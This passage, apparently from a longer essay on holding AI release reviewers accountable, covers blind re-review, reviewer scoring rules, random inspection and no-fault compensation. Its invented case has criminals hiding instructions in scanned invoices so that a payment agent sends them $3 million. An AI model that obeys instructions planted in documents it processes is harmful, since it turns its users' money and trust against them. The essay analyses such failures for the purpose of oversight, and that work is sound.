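The blind re-review is the most useful step but also the most fragile. Eight reviewers is a small sample, so even if none of them would have signed, as many as 31% of comparable reviewers might have. Blind reviewers can't detect a test that the original reviewer invented or left out of the log. They may also share the profession's bad habits, as tugboat owners did when few of them carried radios. The re-review is also a lot of work, so for a minor failure it may be enough to show the file to two colleagues who don't know about the failure.

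### An invented release

Suppose a developer called Marlow builds an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses. An outside reviewer gets ten days and signs a statement that the agent made no wrong payments in 4,000 tests with typed invoices. Six weeks after launch, criminals hide instructions in scanned invoices, and the agent sends them $3 million from 200 businesses. Newspapers report that the reviewer had "cleared" the agent.

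The preserved log records that on the sixth day, the agent prepared a payment to the wrong account but did not send it. The reviewer told Marlow's product manager, who replied that a filter would catch such payments. The reviewer left the episode out of the sign-off.

The contract shows that scanned invoices were outside the scope, because Marlow hadn't finished that feature. Marlow switched it on two weeks after the sign-off. Even for typed invoices, 4,000 tests without a failure would have been compatible with a failure rate of 0.075%, or 75 wrong payments a day if the agent made 100,000.

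Eight fresh reviewers then read this file along with five others. Seven would have signed, but six said that the sign-off should have mentioned the unsent payment. In two of the other files, both from releases that ended well, the original reviewers had left out similar oddities, and the fresh reviewers objected just as often. The omission therefore looks like a bad habit in the field rather than a warning that one careless person buried.

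Worse, according to the interviews, an engineer at Marlow had asked for a new review before the company switched on scanned invoices. Her manager refused because a review would delay the feature by three weeks, although he knew that the existing sign-off did not cover scanned invoices.

The reviewer made an honest reporting error that others in the field also make. Retraining is appropriate, along with a sign-off form with a space for unexplained results. The manager knowingly took a shortcut and should face a disciplinary hearing. The theft adds almost nothing to the case against the reviewer, because even a careful reviewer would have missed a fault in a feature they had no chance to test.

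If the reviewer had deleted the entry from the log, that would have been dishonest and would have deserved a severe sanction, even though the money was stolen through a different feature. If no criminal had found the weakness, the manager's refusal would have been just as bad, but Marlow would probably never have investigated it.

### Scoring a reviewer over many sign-offs

One incident is weak evidence about a reviewer, so an assessor might want to score the reviewer over many releases. The reviewer could attach a probability to each sign-off, such as a 2% chance of a serious incident within a year, and the assessor could later compare these forecasts with what happened.

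Suppose that one of 50 releases has a serious incident, and that a reviewer gave each of them a 2% chance. The Brier score, now counting only the probability of an incident (which halves the numbers compared with the tournament's), is

(0.98² + 49 × 0.02²) ÷ 50 = 0.0196.

The logarithmic score is another option. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what happened, and lower is again better.

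| Forecast for every release | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 20% | 0.0520 | 0.251 |

The Brier score is clearly worse for an alarmist who says 20% every time, but it barely separates a reviewer who estimated the risk correctly from one who called an incident impossible. Tetlock and Mellers made the same point about forecasting summer rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where almost anyone will look accurate by always predicting no rain.

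Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the 0% forecast is unlimited if the disaster happens, which seems right for someone who declared it impossible. But one disputed incident can then decide a reviewer's whole record. The score also can't help until something goes wrong. If the true risk is 2% per release, there is a 36% chance that 50 releases will pass without an incident, and a reviewer who always forecast 0% would then have a perfect score under both rules.

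Neither score can cover blocked releases. Reviewers could also improve their scores by choosing easy cases or arguing that an incident wasn't serious. Tetlock and Mellers gave the example of the food company H. J. Heinz, which paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year. Managers made earnings rise steadily by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, at a cost to the company.

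Scoring predictions about common events would be more useful. For example, a reviewer could predict whether users will find a way past a particular safeguard within a month, or whether a second team will measure a similar failure rate. Twenty such predictions per release would produce 1,000 results from 50 releases, and a reviewer could learn from them within weeks. But skill at these predictions may not transfer to forecasting catastrophes. Tetlock and Mellers noted that political forecasters who are accurate in one area are only slightly more likely to be accurate in another.

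### Box-ticking, hidden effort and redress

People who distrust process rules expect them to turn into paperwork. Tetlock and Mellers warned that staff may focus on convincing superiors of their rigour instead of understanding the world. They also observed that people tend to want outcome rules for organisations they distrust. For example, critics of big companies ask for hiring statistics, and critics of state schools ask for test results. Someone who thinks AI companies and their reviewers are too close will likewise put little faith in well-kept records.

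The 737 MAX shows that the worry is justified, because Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The blind re-review gives some protection, since fresh reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the sign-off, not whether the form is complete. It also helps to keep the requirements few. Reviewers should have to record their limits, unexplained results and estimated probabilities, but a list of 200 compulsory tests would encourage them to stop thinking about what else could go wrong once they had finished it.

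A better objection is that some effort leaves no trace. A file shows which tests a reviewer ran, but not whether the reviewer spent an evening trying to think of a better one. Economists call this the hidden-action problem. In the simplest model, output is effort plus luck, and an employer who sees only output can pay people partly by results to make them work harder. The more output depends on luck, the greater the risk that people who work hard will be paid less because they were unlucky.

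Suppose that a careless reviewer saves $20,000 of work per review, and that serious incidents follow 2% of careful reviews and 6% of careless ones. A penalty for each incident would have to be at least $500,000 to make carelessness unprofitable, and careful reviewers would lose an average of $10,000 per review through bad luck. Now suppose that an inspector instead examines one file in ten at random, whatever the outcome, and faults 80% of the careless files examined and 5% of the careful ones. A penalty of about $267,000 would then be enough, and careful reviewers would lose an average of about $1,300 per review.

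| | Penalty needed | Average loss to a careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Punish every incident | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Inspect one file in ten | $267,000 | $1,300 |

With these invented figures, random inspection is much fairer and also catches carelessness that did no harm. If inspectors can't tell good files from bad ones, that advantage disappears and outcomes are the better evidence, even though they depend partly on luck. In a young field, some of the most valuable effort is probably invisible, which is a reason to reward reviewers who find new kinds of failure.

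The businesses that lost $3 million to Marlow's agent suffered the same loss whether the reviewer was careless or unlucky, and it would be unjust to leave them with it merely because everyone had followed a good process. A duty to compensate them need not depend on blaming an individual. New Zealand's public accident scheme, for example, pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation.

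When an AI system causes harm, the developer is usually the best organisation to pay for it. The developer chose to release the system, earns money from it, and decides how much time and access reviewers get. If it had to pay for the harm whether or not anyone was negligent, it would have a reason to buy better reviews. It would also have less to fear from a tester's candid notes, because a claim would no longer depend on whether somebody had ignored a warning.

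Compensation has drawbacks. A rich company might treat it as an ordinary business expense, and a small one could go bankrupt unless insurance is compulsory. Victims would still have to show that the system caused their loss, which may be difficult when a chatbot was only one of several influences. Many people also want more than money. The families who spoke to the Williams review wanted an honest explanation, and a company may pay quickly in the hope of avoiding one. Compensation should therefore come with a published account of what happened, and it should not protect anyone who lied or knowingly took a serious risk. The developer should also be unable to use a contract to make an honest reviewer pay the compensation.
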